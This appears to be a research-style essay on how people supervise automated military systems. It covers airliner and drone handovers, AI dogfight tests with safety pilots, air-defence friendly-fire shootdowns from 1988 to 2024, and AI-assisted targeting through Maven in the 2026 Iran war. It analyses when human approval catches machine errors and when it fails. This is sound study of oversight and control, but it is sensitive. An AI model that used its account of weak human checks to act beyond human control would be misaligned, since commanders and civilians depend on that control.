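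Ice crystals had blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. When the speeds became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. The flight controls also changed from "normal law" to "alternate law", which lacks the hard limits Airbus uses to prevent a stall however hard the pilot pulls on the stick. The copilots now had to fly by hand at high altitude without that protection.

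The crew heard the disconnection alarm and saw that the speed readings were wrong. A list of fault messages appeared, but none clearly identified the inconsistent airspeeds as the cause. The aircraft was still flying normally, and they could have kept it safe by holding a suitable pitch and thrust. Valid speeds returned within about a minute.

Instead, the copilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. It then stopped, although the stall had deepened, because the computers rejected the angle readings once the measured speed was very low. When the pilot briefly lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The captain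 returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection and had not seen the situation develop.

The crew of Air France 447 noticed the failure almost immediately and had working controls, but they failed at diagnosis. The BEA concluded that they never understood that they were in a stall. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the bureau on the "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path". By pulling up, the crew left themselves only a few minutes to recover, a limit that losing the autopilot had not imposed.

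The BEA concluded that startle played a major role in the early inputs and in the pilots' failure to understand the situation. It also found that neither copilot had practised manual handling at high altitude with unreliable airspeeds. Automation bias may also have contributed. The flight director, a display that shows pilots which way to steer, reappeared several times and sometimes indicated that the nose should go up. The investigators thought this might have encouraged the pilot to raise the nose, but they could not establish whether he was following the display.

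The accident fits the out-of-the-loop experiments well, but a single crash is little evidence of how often crews recover. The BEA also studied 13 earlier cases in which crews of similar aircraft lost reliable speed readings and kept control. Poor recovery is a serious risk when crews must suddenly take over from automation, but it is not the usual outcome.

### Steering, stopping and lost links

A military operator may not be able to take manual control. Some drones let the crew fly by hand, while others accept only a new route or an order to return. A missile's operator may be able to abort it but cannot fly it back.

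| System | What a person may be able to do | What happens without the link |
|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted aircraft | Fly by hand, or send it home | It follows a stored plan, such as circling or returning |
| Drone that flies between set points | Change the route, hold or recall it | It follows a stored plan |
| Missile after launch | Redirect or destroy it, if its design allows | It continues, or destroys itself if programmed to |
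| Air-defence battery | Cease fire, or change to manual control | The local crew can still stop new launches |
| Drone boat | Steer it or stop its engine | It stops, returns or carries on, depending on its settings |

Vogl and colleagues recommend that automation give pilots clear signals and ample warning before it hands over control. This is possible when a drone approaches the edge of an area it can handle, but much harder when the failure itself causes the handover, as on Flight 447. A handover also does not help if the person cannot send commands.

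When an uncrewed aircraft loses its radio link, its operators cannot take over until the link is restored. Designers therefore have to choose the aircraft's response in advance, and that stored plan can also fail. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link during a test in Maryland. A software fault kept it from following its return plan, and it flew into restricted airspace near Washington before operators regained control. In September 2009 an American fighter shot down an armed Reaper drone over Afghanistan after the drone's crew lost control of it.

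Even a stored plan that runs correctly may be wrong for the circumstances. Returning home is sensible over a test range, but in war it may take the drone through an area where friendly batteries are firing at unidentified aircraft. An enemy who jams the link may also be sending false position signals. In some places, circling and waiting is safer for people on the ground, but it uses fuel and makes the drone an easy target.

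In 2006, Anthony Tvaryanas and two colleagues classified 221 American military drone mishaps from a ten-year period and found human causes in about 60 per cent. Craig Whitlock of the Washington Post counted more than 400 major crashes of large American military drones between 2001 and 2013. In more than a quarter of the accidents the newspaper examined, crews had lost the link to the drone around the time of the crash.

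These figures show that both problems are common in accidents, but they cannot be used to calculate a recovery rate. Crash counts usually leave out drones that their crews saved after a failure, and "human causes" include ordinary flying errors and poor maintenance. *US Navy reports highest number of Class A aviation, afloat mishaps* (Ceder, 2026) reports a ten-year high in the Navy's most serious accidents with aircraft and vessels. We cannot tell whether automation contributed to the rise without flying and sailing hours and separate figures for uncrewed craft.

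### Drone boats in US Navy tests

On 23 June 2025 a support boat was towing a drone boat out of a harbour in California when the drone's engine started. The drone accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. In DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a Navy spokesperson blamed "an inadvertent command" but did not answer when asked whether it came from a person or a technical fault. The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* attributes the command to a person.

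Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled*, a blog post that reprints an account of the accident, gives more detail. An operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that disabled a safety lock meant to keep the drone from switching to autonomous control. The captain had no way to take over the drone. After he fell in, it turned and came towards him at speed. Another captain put his boat in the way, and a third boat pulled the man out. The episode lasted about three minutes.

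If this account is right, the captain noticed the failure at once but could not respond through the drone's controls. The dock operator could send it commands but had not realised what the earlier message had done. Adding up one person's reaction times would miss this problem, because the steps of recovery were split between people. A stop control on the towing boat might have helped more than a more attentive operator on the dock. People recovered the situation using other boats, but such help would be harder to arrange for a drone patrolling far out at sea.

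Two drone boats collided in another California test the following month. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a Saronic boat had stalled and that officials were trying to fix a software fault when a BlackSea Technologies boat hit it. The BlackSea boat rode over the Saronic boat's deck and landed back in the water. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved human error and software failures, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and another supplier's autonomy software.

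The operators had noticed the stalled boat and were diagnosing it, but the boat that was still moving was the more urgent danger. The fan-out estimate does not account for overlapping demands like these. A simple rule that stops every nearby boat when one stalls would give operators more time, though in combat it might also stop the whole group in front of an enemy.

The Navy has since used such boats more widely. In June 2026 a Saronic Corsair found and recovered two American aviators whose helicopter had gone down near the Strait of Hormuz, according to Small Wars Journal's *Meet the Drone Boat That Just Made Military History* (2026). Barrett's *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026) reports that first exercise for BlackSea's Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), the type that Reuters identified in the collision. Seck's *US Navy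 wants more visible role for drone boats* (2026) reports that a larger type of drone vessel was on its first deployment by October.

MarineLink reports that the GARC had patrolled for more than 450 hours during American operations against Iran, and that another failed test had left one of the boats inoperable. Time at sea is better evidence than a demonstration, but 450 hours is not much. Even if there had been no serious accidents in that time, a standard calculation would rule out only accident rates above about one per 150 hours, with 95 per cent confidence.

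### Safety pilots on the X-62A

The US Air Force tests AI in fighter manoeuvres on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that software can fly, with safety pilots on board who can switch the software off. Between December 2022 and September 2023, the aircraft made 21 test flights for a DARPA programme. In the later flights, the AI fought mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human. DARPA reported that the safety pilots never had to switch the software off during the dogfights.

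The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at speeds of up to 1,200 miles an hour. Two jets closing at that speed on a collision course would cover the last 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds. In that time, a pilot could hardly notice the error, decide that the AI was not about to turn away, and take over. Safety therefore depends on limits the test team sets beforehand, such as minimum distances and automatic cut-offs, and on a pilot who intervenes well before the last second.

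The flights are good evidence that test crews can evaluate an AI pilot safely, but they provide little evidence about how ordinary pilots would recover from its mistakes. A safety pilot expects trouble, knows the day's test plan and has no enemy to fight, whereas a pilot supervising uncrewed wingmen has other work and cannot manually fly the one that is malfunctioning.

### When the aircraft rescues the pilot

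On many American F-16s, automation can take over from the pilot in an emergency. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) entered service on the F-16 in 2014 and later on the F-35. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not reacted, the system rolls it upright, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot.

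In May 2016 a student pilot blacked out during a hard turn in Arizona, and his F-16 went into a steep dive. His instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover, but he could not respond. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive. More training or a better warning could not have got the student through the four steps in time, because he was unconscious.

By the early 2020s the Air Force and the manufacturer had credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. These claims are better supported than most safety claims about automation, because flight data can show that an aircraft was heading for the ground and that the pilot had not pulled up. However, a count of rescues does not show how often the system has failed to prevent a crash.

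Its designers put avoiding harm first, not interfering with the pilot second and preventing collisions third, so they made it wait until almost the last moment, when a competent pilot would already have pulled up. Intervening earlier would leave more room above the ground, but it would also interrupt deliberate low flying and tempt pilots to switch the system off.

Pilots' trust seems to have followed from this restraint and from the system's record. Joseph Lyons and others surveyed 142 operational F-16 pilots in a 2016 study and found that trust depended on the pilot, the situation and what the pilot had learned about the system. In interviews published by Nhut Ho and colleagues in 2017, pilots cited the lives Auto GCAS had saved and generally trusted it, though they remained somewhat sceptical. However, a display cue that warns of an approaching activation could change how they flew. A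 pilot who used the cue to judge how low to fly would be relying on the rescue system during normal flight, and would have less margin if its map or position data were wrong.

Auto GCAS has an unusually clear task because hitting the ground is always a mistake, the terrain is not an opponent trying to deceive the aircraft, and an unnecessary pull-up usually does little harm. An automatic system for stopping attacks on friendly aircraft would have to identify which aircraft were friendly, and that may be the judgement that had already failed.

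## Air-defence shootdowns of 1988, 2003 and 2024

American air-defence crews have mistaken harmless aircraft for attackers in four well-documented shootdowns. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and in 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down another F/A-18 over the Red Sea. All of these crews used highly automated systems, but automation bias does not explain every case, because the crew of the Vincennes would have done better to trust their display.

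### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The ship's Aegis radar detected the airliner 47 nautical miles away. About seven minutes later the Vincennes fired two missiles at it, killing all of the roughly 290 people on board.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) analysed the ship's recordings, which show an aircraft climbing steadily inside a civil air corridor and transmitting in Mode III, the identification mode that airliners use. But early in the flight, an operator's console also picked up a single reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The operator had aimed the query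 at the Bandar Abbas area, and the aim did not automatically follow the airliner, so the reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground.

The operator announced an F-14, and most of the team accepted it. As the aircraft came closer, another crew member repeatedly called out that it was descending and speeding up, though his own console would have shown it climbing. Medical experts suggested that this was "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress misperceives information to fit what they already expect. The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence had warned of one that weekend, F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas, and the aircraft did not answer radio warnings. The regional task force's rules also labelled every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy".

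*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a short history by the director of the Navy's historical branch, adds a problem with how the system numbered tracks. The captain asked about the aircraft using a number that the computer had since given to an American jet over the Gulf of Oman. That jet was descending, so he got a correct answer about the wrong aircraft. General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation as head of US Central Command, concluded instead that the crew member calling out the descent could not have been reading it from his console. If Cox is right, the system's design helped mislead the crew, while Crist's explanation points to expectation and stress.

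The captain, William Rogers, learned of the possible threat about four minutes before he decided to fire, and had less than a minute to make the decision. The first report that the aircraft was descending came only 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire. He was also directing the gun battle, with one gun out of action and the ship heeling in a hard turn. He had permission to fire at 20 miles but waited because the aircraft was not emitting a fighter's electronic signals.

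Several people could have stopped the attack. The large screens that the senior officers watched could not show altitude, but Rogers's main adviser on air threats had it on a console directly in front of him. He did not check it, and later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". Rogers had moved this adviser into a new position and left an inexperienced officer in a post that should have provided a second check. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner. The commander of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had already reached that conclusion. According to Cox, he did not pass it on because he assumed that the Vincennes had a better picture from Aegis.

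The reviewers disagreed about how much the false report that the aircraft was descending mattered. Crist thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have determined the decision, because an unidentified aircraft would still have been approaching without answering. Both judged that Rogers had acted reasonably given what his crew told him, and Crowe put the main responsibility on Iran. Crowe found that Aegis had worked as designed but recommended displays that highlighted the vital data and showed whether an aircraft was climbing.

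Aegis supplied the aircraft's height, course and code, but as Crowe pointed out, people still had to decide what kind of aircraft it was. Kahn and colleagues therefore overstate what the system could do when they write, in their 2024 study of automation bias, that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. A disguised fighter could also have climbed and transmitted in Mode III. Even so, the data fitted an airliner much better than a diving F-14.

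The adviser relied on what his shipmates told him without checking it, much as a pilot might obey a false fire warning. The clearest deference to a machine that day was on the Sides, whose commander had the right answer but kept quiet because he trusted another ship's computer.

### A Tornado taken for a missile

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) sets out the British board of inquiry's findings. The battery's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The computer's criteria for these missiles were broad enough to cover the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it descended towards its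 base. The system sent an identification query but received no reply.

The Patriot crew believed they were under attack and had about a minute to decide. Their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and waiting could have been fatal if the target had been a missile.

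The battalion headquarters had a wider view of the airspace, but the battery could reach it only through a radio relay at another battery, because its own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's encrypted mode had failed, most likely because of a power fault that gave no warning in the cockpit, so its crew did not know to follow the procedure for aircraft without working identification. The missing codes would have helped only if the power fault had left Mode 1 working.

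The British board listed eight contributory factors, including the criteria, the rules of engagement, the training and the Tornado's faulty equipment. It also listed "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off from its headquarters, not that the computer fired by itself. U.S. Central Command reached a narrower verdict, blaming the failed identification equipment and finding no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The equipment failure explains why one piece of evidence was missing, but not why the system and its crew treated that gap as sufficient reason to fire.

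The crew made a commission error by firing, but the case for automation bias is weaker. The board identified no contrary evidence on the crew's screen that they could have checked in the minute available. The crew had learned not to question the label, but even a sceptical crew would have had little to check it against.

### The F/A-18 and the second look

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second look at each target before a battery could fire. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who led the service's later work on operator vigilance, describes the new procedure in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so they could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

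On 2 April, by Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered the batteries to ready their launchers. He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the supposed target, it switched on its own seeker and detected a Navy F/A-18. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

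The safeguard failed because the batteries were in a mode in which an order to prepare to fire made them fire. Hawley thinks the director either did not know which mode they were in or forgot under pressure. A separate command to fire would have preserved the second check before launch.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes a different account from Central Command, in which two batteries and the command centre all mistook the jet itself for a missile, and each report made the others more confident. The centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley's account is more convincing in one respect, because it explains how a weapon aimed at something much faster hit a jet, which Central Command's summary did not. But the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, warned that there was often too little data to establish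 the exact causes of the 2003 incidents.

The batteries' agreement was good evidence of a real missile only if their errors were independent. If each battery had a 1 per cent chance of showing a false missile at a given moment, independent errors would coincide once in 10,000 moments, but a shared source of interference could produce both errors once in 100. Operators who did not know about the shared source would have been far too confident that the missile was real.

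There was very little time to work this out. The second battery detected the supposed missile within seconds of the first, and Hawley describes ballistic-missile engagements as too fast and complex for people to take part in directly. Somebody could still have terminated the interceptor in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not doing so. Hawley considers this hindsight and doubts that the launch crew knew for certain they had hit an F/A-18. Central Command later announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

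After the second shootdown, the Air Force withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence. The units did not fire again during the invasion. Hawley points out that this restriction largely ended Patriot's role in the fighting, because permission to fire could take longer to arrive than a ballistic missile. The restriction worked out well only because no more missiles came.

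Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports on a briefing in which the Army acknowledged that too few aircraft had been positively identified already in earlier exercises. The Army urged crews to operate the system manually. The Defense Science Board also criticised the identification equipment and the weak links between air-defence units. It judged Patriot's largely automatic procedures better suited to heavy missile attacks than to a war with thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile.

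### When human approval adds nothing

Hawley traces these procedures to the origin of Patriot's automatic mode. Its engineers adapted the logic from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, although Patriot works in lower and more crowded airspace. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which units used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. The Army became confident in it and reduced its crews' training and experience. Hawley warned of the dangers in an unpublished 1992 paper, and a member of the Army's 2003 investigating team later said Hawley had predicted everything that happened.

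Hawley concludes that a crew without adequate training turns an automated weapon into "a de facto fully automated system". To supervise a machine, a person has to know when it is likely to be wrong. Crews learn this by working through difficult cases, but the Army's rote drills taught them to complete a procedure. A crew that has practised only the procedure has no grounds for refusing any of the machine's recommendations, so it approves them all.

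Let *h* be the share of wrong recommendations that a crew refuses, and *f* the share of right recommendations that it refuses.

| Who decides | Wrong recommendations refused (*h*) | Right recommendations refused (*f*) |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic mode | 0% | 0% |
| Crew that approves everything | 0% | 0% |
| Crew that refuses one in five at random | 20% | 20% |
| Crew that can recognise errors (illustrative) | 60% | 5% |

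The first two rows have the same result, although the crew takes longer. The random crew saves a share of friendly aircraft but lets through the same share of real missiles. Human approval improves the system's judgement only when *h* is higher than *f*, and training is useful if it widens that gap.

The Tornado case shows a weakness in Hawley's argument about training. The British board described the Patriot crew as fully trained, though they had practised on generic threats and not on identifying false alarms. Hawley could call that training inadequate, but if every crew that misses an error counts as inadequately trained, no shootdown could prove him wrong. A fair test would give crews with different training the same planted errors and compare how often each group misses them.

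Training also cannot supply missing information. A more expert crew in Kuwait might have asked more questions, but it would still have lacked a direct link to headquarters. Hawley partly accepts this point, writing that he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for this kind of work and that in many respects it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise complex automation reliably.

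### Army and Navy practice

Kahn and colleagues compare the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis to show that the Army chose to trust automatic operation. The two systems have very similar settings, but Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify each track, who could do so by hand even when Aegis was in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual also warned that the identification equipment might not be working properly.

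Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army favoured the system's judgement and the Navy favoured people's, and that either approach can end in disaster. They add that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong track. This is consistent with the British board's statement that the crew launched the missile in the Tornado case, but not with Hawley's account of the F/A-18.

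The comparison shows that two organisations can use similar machines very differently, but it is weak evidence about which approach is safer, because it rests on a few shootdowns 15 years apart. The missions also differed, since Patriot was mainly used against ballistic missiles, which leave less time for human judgement.

Despite its scepticism, the Navy manual told crews to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and no correct reply arrived. A sailor following this rule could fire at a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, as the Patriot crew had done. In December 2024, a month after Kahn and colleagues published their comparison, a Navy cruiser with faulty identification equipment fired on its own side.

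### The USS Gettysburg

In December 2024 the Gettysburg was defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea against drones and missiles from Yemen's Houthi movement. Shortly before midnight GMT on 21 December, it fired at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier, with about a minute between the shots. The first crew ejected before the missile hit their jet. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

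The Navy released its 152-page investigation a year later. Air Force Times reports that the ship's crew had tagged the two jets as "unknown" instead of "friendly" and then mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser's identification system was faulty and that the ship kept losing Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar aircraft overhead had equipment problems too.

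The crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed and that Link 16 and the identification system were working. Sailors had seen frequent identification faults during the deployment, but the people on watch that night did not know the system was down, so they read too much into the lack of a friendly reply. If enemies never answer and friendly aircraft answer 99 per cent of the time, silence is 100 times as likely from an enemy as from a friend, but only about twice as likely if faulty equipment loses half of the friendly replies.

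The clearest evidence about timing is that the battle watch captain let almost five minutes pass after the first report of an engagement without ordering anyone to hold or cease fire. At 11:25 p.m., the strike group's legal officer noticed friendly symbols on what the crew had labelled a cruise missile, and somebody called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The captain's delay did not cause the first shootdown, and only a very quick order could have protected the second jet, but it endangered any other aircraft still returning to the carrier.

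Other people could have prevented the first shot. The carrier's air wing had prepared an air-defence briefing that did not reach every unit, and nobody acknowledged some messages about returning aircraft. The captain, Justin Hodges, was surprised to learn that strike jets had switched to defending the group and called his superiors about it. TWZ reports that some people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire during the attack.

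Investigators put most of the blame on Hodges, whose decision they judged wrong given all the information available to him. They also found that he had lost track of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025), the investigators faulted people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs, failing to voice concerns and relying too much on the ship's technology.

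U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) gives three organisational causes. The cruiser Gettysburg had trained too little with the strike group, the group lacked cohesion, and the cruiser's crew lacked "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior is making a mistake. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. One strike group official told investigators that their joint exercise had been too short to retry anything that did not work.

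The Navy relieved Hodges of command in January 2025. It has also spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and found that the identification problem affected ships across the fleet, which makes it harder to treat the shootdown as one captain's mistake. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who signed off on the investigation, wrote that he had failed to assess the combined risk from poor equipment and inexperience.

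The 1988 and 2024 reviewers also judged the two captains by different standards. Crist and Crowe asked whether Rogers had acted reasonably on what his crew told him. The Gettysburg investigators judged Hodges's decision against all the information available to him. Rogers was also wrong by that standard, because a console a few feet away showed the airliner climbing. Rogers received a medal at the end of his tour, while Hodges lost his command. Official blame therefore does not reliably show which crew relied more on its machines.

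### Comparing the explanations

Each shootdown had several causes, but their importance varied.

| Explanation | Vincennes, 1988 | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18, 2003 | Gettysburg, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Weak: the crew overlooked correct data | Possible: they trusted the label but had little to check it against | Uncertain: accounts differ on whether anyone meant to fire | Moderate: investigators found too much reliance on technology |
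| Expectation under stress | Strong: the crew expected an F-14 attack | Moderate: they were watching for missiles | Moderate: reports reinforced each other | Strong: they expected missiles and thought friendly aircraft had landed |
| Bad or missing data | Moderate: one misleading military reply, and perhaps a reused track number | Strong: failed identification and broad criteria | Strong in Hawley's account: a false track | Strong: faulty identification, data link and radar coverage |
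| Organisation | Moderate: a weakened second check and a hostile default label | Strong: training, rules and poor communications | Strong: a confusing safeguard | Strong: little joint training and weak challenge |

Asking what would have prevented each shootdown helps to weigh the explanations. On the Vincennes, checking the aircraft's altitude might have been enough, though Crowe doubted it. Working identification equipment would have saved the Tornado and very probably the aircraft the Gettysburg shot down. In Hawley's account, White would have survived if the director had known what his order would do.

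By this test, bad data and poor organisation explain more of the losses than automation bias does. The test has limits because several changes could each have prevented the same shootdown. Automation bias could also have made bad data more dangerous. A Gettysburg crew that doubted its equipment might have asked the carrier which aircraft were still in the air, and the investigators' criticism implies that the crew should have asked.

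Expectation and automation bias can be hard to tell apart. If a screen shows a missile to a crew that is expecting one, either could lead them to fire. The Vincennes is the most informative case because the crew's expectation conflicted with the data, and they followed their expectation. An investigator who finds that a crew fired on a wrong label should therefore ask whether they would have believed the label if they had not been expecting an attack.

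### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

In 2026 the United States lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait, reportedly because a fighter pilot shot them down by mistake. If so, friendly fire can bring down an aircraft even when no ground battery or automatic launch mode is involved. The Defense Science Board describes a similar mistake in 2003, when the crew of an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that they mistook for an enemy missile site.

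These incidents show that problems such as crowded airspace, failed identification and fear of attack can mislead a pilot as well as a missile crew. They do not show what happens without automation, because modern fighters have radar, identification equipment and computers of their own. Blaming automation for the same mistake in an automated battery would require evidence that people with less automation made fewer such mistakes in similar conditions, though many readers would have blamed it without that evidence.

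### The missing count of correct refusals

These shootdown cases, like the drone crash counts, leave out the successes. Investigators rarely have reason to study an operator who rejected a false hostile label, so nobody can calculate how often people catch the machine's errors.

If Patriot had wrongly labelled friendly aircraft as missiles four times in 2003 and crews had fired twice, they would have caught half of the errors. If it had made 200 such errors, the same two shootdowns would mean that crews had caught 99 per cent. The first figure would support Hawley's argument, while the second would suggest that most crews supervised the system well and that the errors were too frequent.

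The evidence does not show which is closer to the truth. In *Blue On Blue*, a local television investigation, Riggs (2004) asked whether chronic problems with the newly upgraded Patriot had contributed to White's death. If false tracks were common, crews must have held fire on most of them. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls in the 1991 Gulf War, but anecdotes are not enough to calculate a rate. A close call does not always show good judgement either, since the crew may have held fire only because the target moved out of range.

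The Gettysburg's third target would be a useful example of human oversight if an operator recognised the jet and stopped the engagement, because the same team that failed twice would also have correctly refused to fire. The case provides little evidence about human oversight if the ship held fire for some other reason.

Armed forces may be able to collect better evidence on ordinary patrols. In 1988, investigators could reconstruct every button press by the Vincennes's main console operators and what their screens showed. With similar recordings from patrols, armed forces could count how often a system wrongly labels an aircraft hostile and how often the crew corrects it. They would also need to count the real threats that crews wrongly dismissed, because a crew that rejected every recommendation would never shoot down a friendly aircraft.

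## Human approval of targets recommended by software

Staff in a targeting cell rarely see the target themselves, so they base their approval on a record. If the record is wrong and nothing else on the screen contradicts it, even a careful reviewer will approve a bad target.

### How Maven proposes a target

The main American targeting program is the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how it works. Maven combines satellite images, radar data and reports from human sources, while a language model such as Anthropic's Claude scans and summarises documents. Maven can then suggest targets, help staff rank them, and calculate the munitions and fuel that a strike would need. Staff plan the strike by clicking and dragging, which takes minutes instead of hours or days, and a commander decides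 whether to attack.

Senior US officials said the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons in the 2026 war against Iran, as Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

Software that recommends targets can mislead the person approving them by misidentifying an object, for example by marking a bus as a missile launcher. Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at about 60 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. The software has probably improved since then.

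Maven can also pass on an outdated record even when its image recognition makes no errors. If a building has been on a target list for years, Maven does not need to recognise it, so better image recognition would not reveal that the record is outdated unless somebody used it to examine the building again.

### What an approver needs

To catch an error, an approver needs evidence that does not come from the source of the error, enough time to examine it, and the authority to refuse.

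A reviewer can mistake a software recommendation for independent evidence. Suppose a database entry has a 90 per cent chance of being right, and the software recommends a site because of that entry. A reviewer who treats the entry and the recommendation as independent sources, each with odds of 9 to 1 of being right, will multiply the odds to get 81 to 1 and put the chance of a mistake at about 1 per cent. The chance is still 10 per cent, because the software has only repeated the entry.

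Extra reviewers do not solve this problem if they all read the same outdated entry. One reviewer with a new satellite image would help more. Similarly, extra crew members add little when they all watch the same processed picture.

The time available to check each target depends on how many targets a commander wants and how many people review them. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war against Iran and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Spending half an hour on each of 1,000 targets would take 42 people working a 12-hour shift. A commander who assigns only three people leaves them about two minutes per target, whatever the written procedure requires.

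Reviewers have the authority to refuse a target if they can take it off the list until somebody resolves their doubts, rather than only add a comment. In September 2026, witnesses warned Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

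### The strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. The school stood beside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. A UN fact-finding mission found that the US had hit the school with two cruise missiles and killed 157 people, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission saw reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The Associated Press, in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026), also concluded that at least one American missile had struck the school.

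There is strong evidence that American missiles hit the school, and the main dispute is over why they did. President Trump blamed Iran without offering evidence, and by September the US military had still not officially accepted responsibility. Counts of the dead range from 156 to 175.

Most of the evidence on that point comes from anonymous officials. The Pentagon opened an inquiry in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to hold back the findings until after the midterm elections. The elections took place on 3 November, and O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the Pentagon had not yet released the findings.

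### A note that never reached the database

The Los Angeles Times gives the most detailed account of the faulty record, which The Decoder summarises in *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The United States had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several more times, but nobody updated its entry.

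The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Similar problems had occurred earlier and outside Iran. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old, and in 2020 a congressional watchdog reported long-standing faults in the system.

CNN reported in July that the databases had contained warnings about the problem. According to Век's *Удар по школе в Минабе* (2026), a Russian newspaper's summary, the planning system displayed warnings that the intelligence was more than ten years old and needed rechecking, and the command ignored them. PressTV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) attributes the decision to senior commanders. PressTV is an Iranian state outlet with an obvious interest in blaming the United States, but O'Connor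 also lists ignored warnings among the causes that news organisations have reported.

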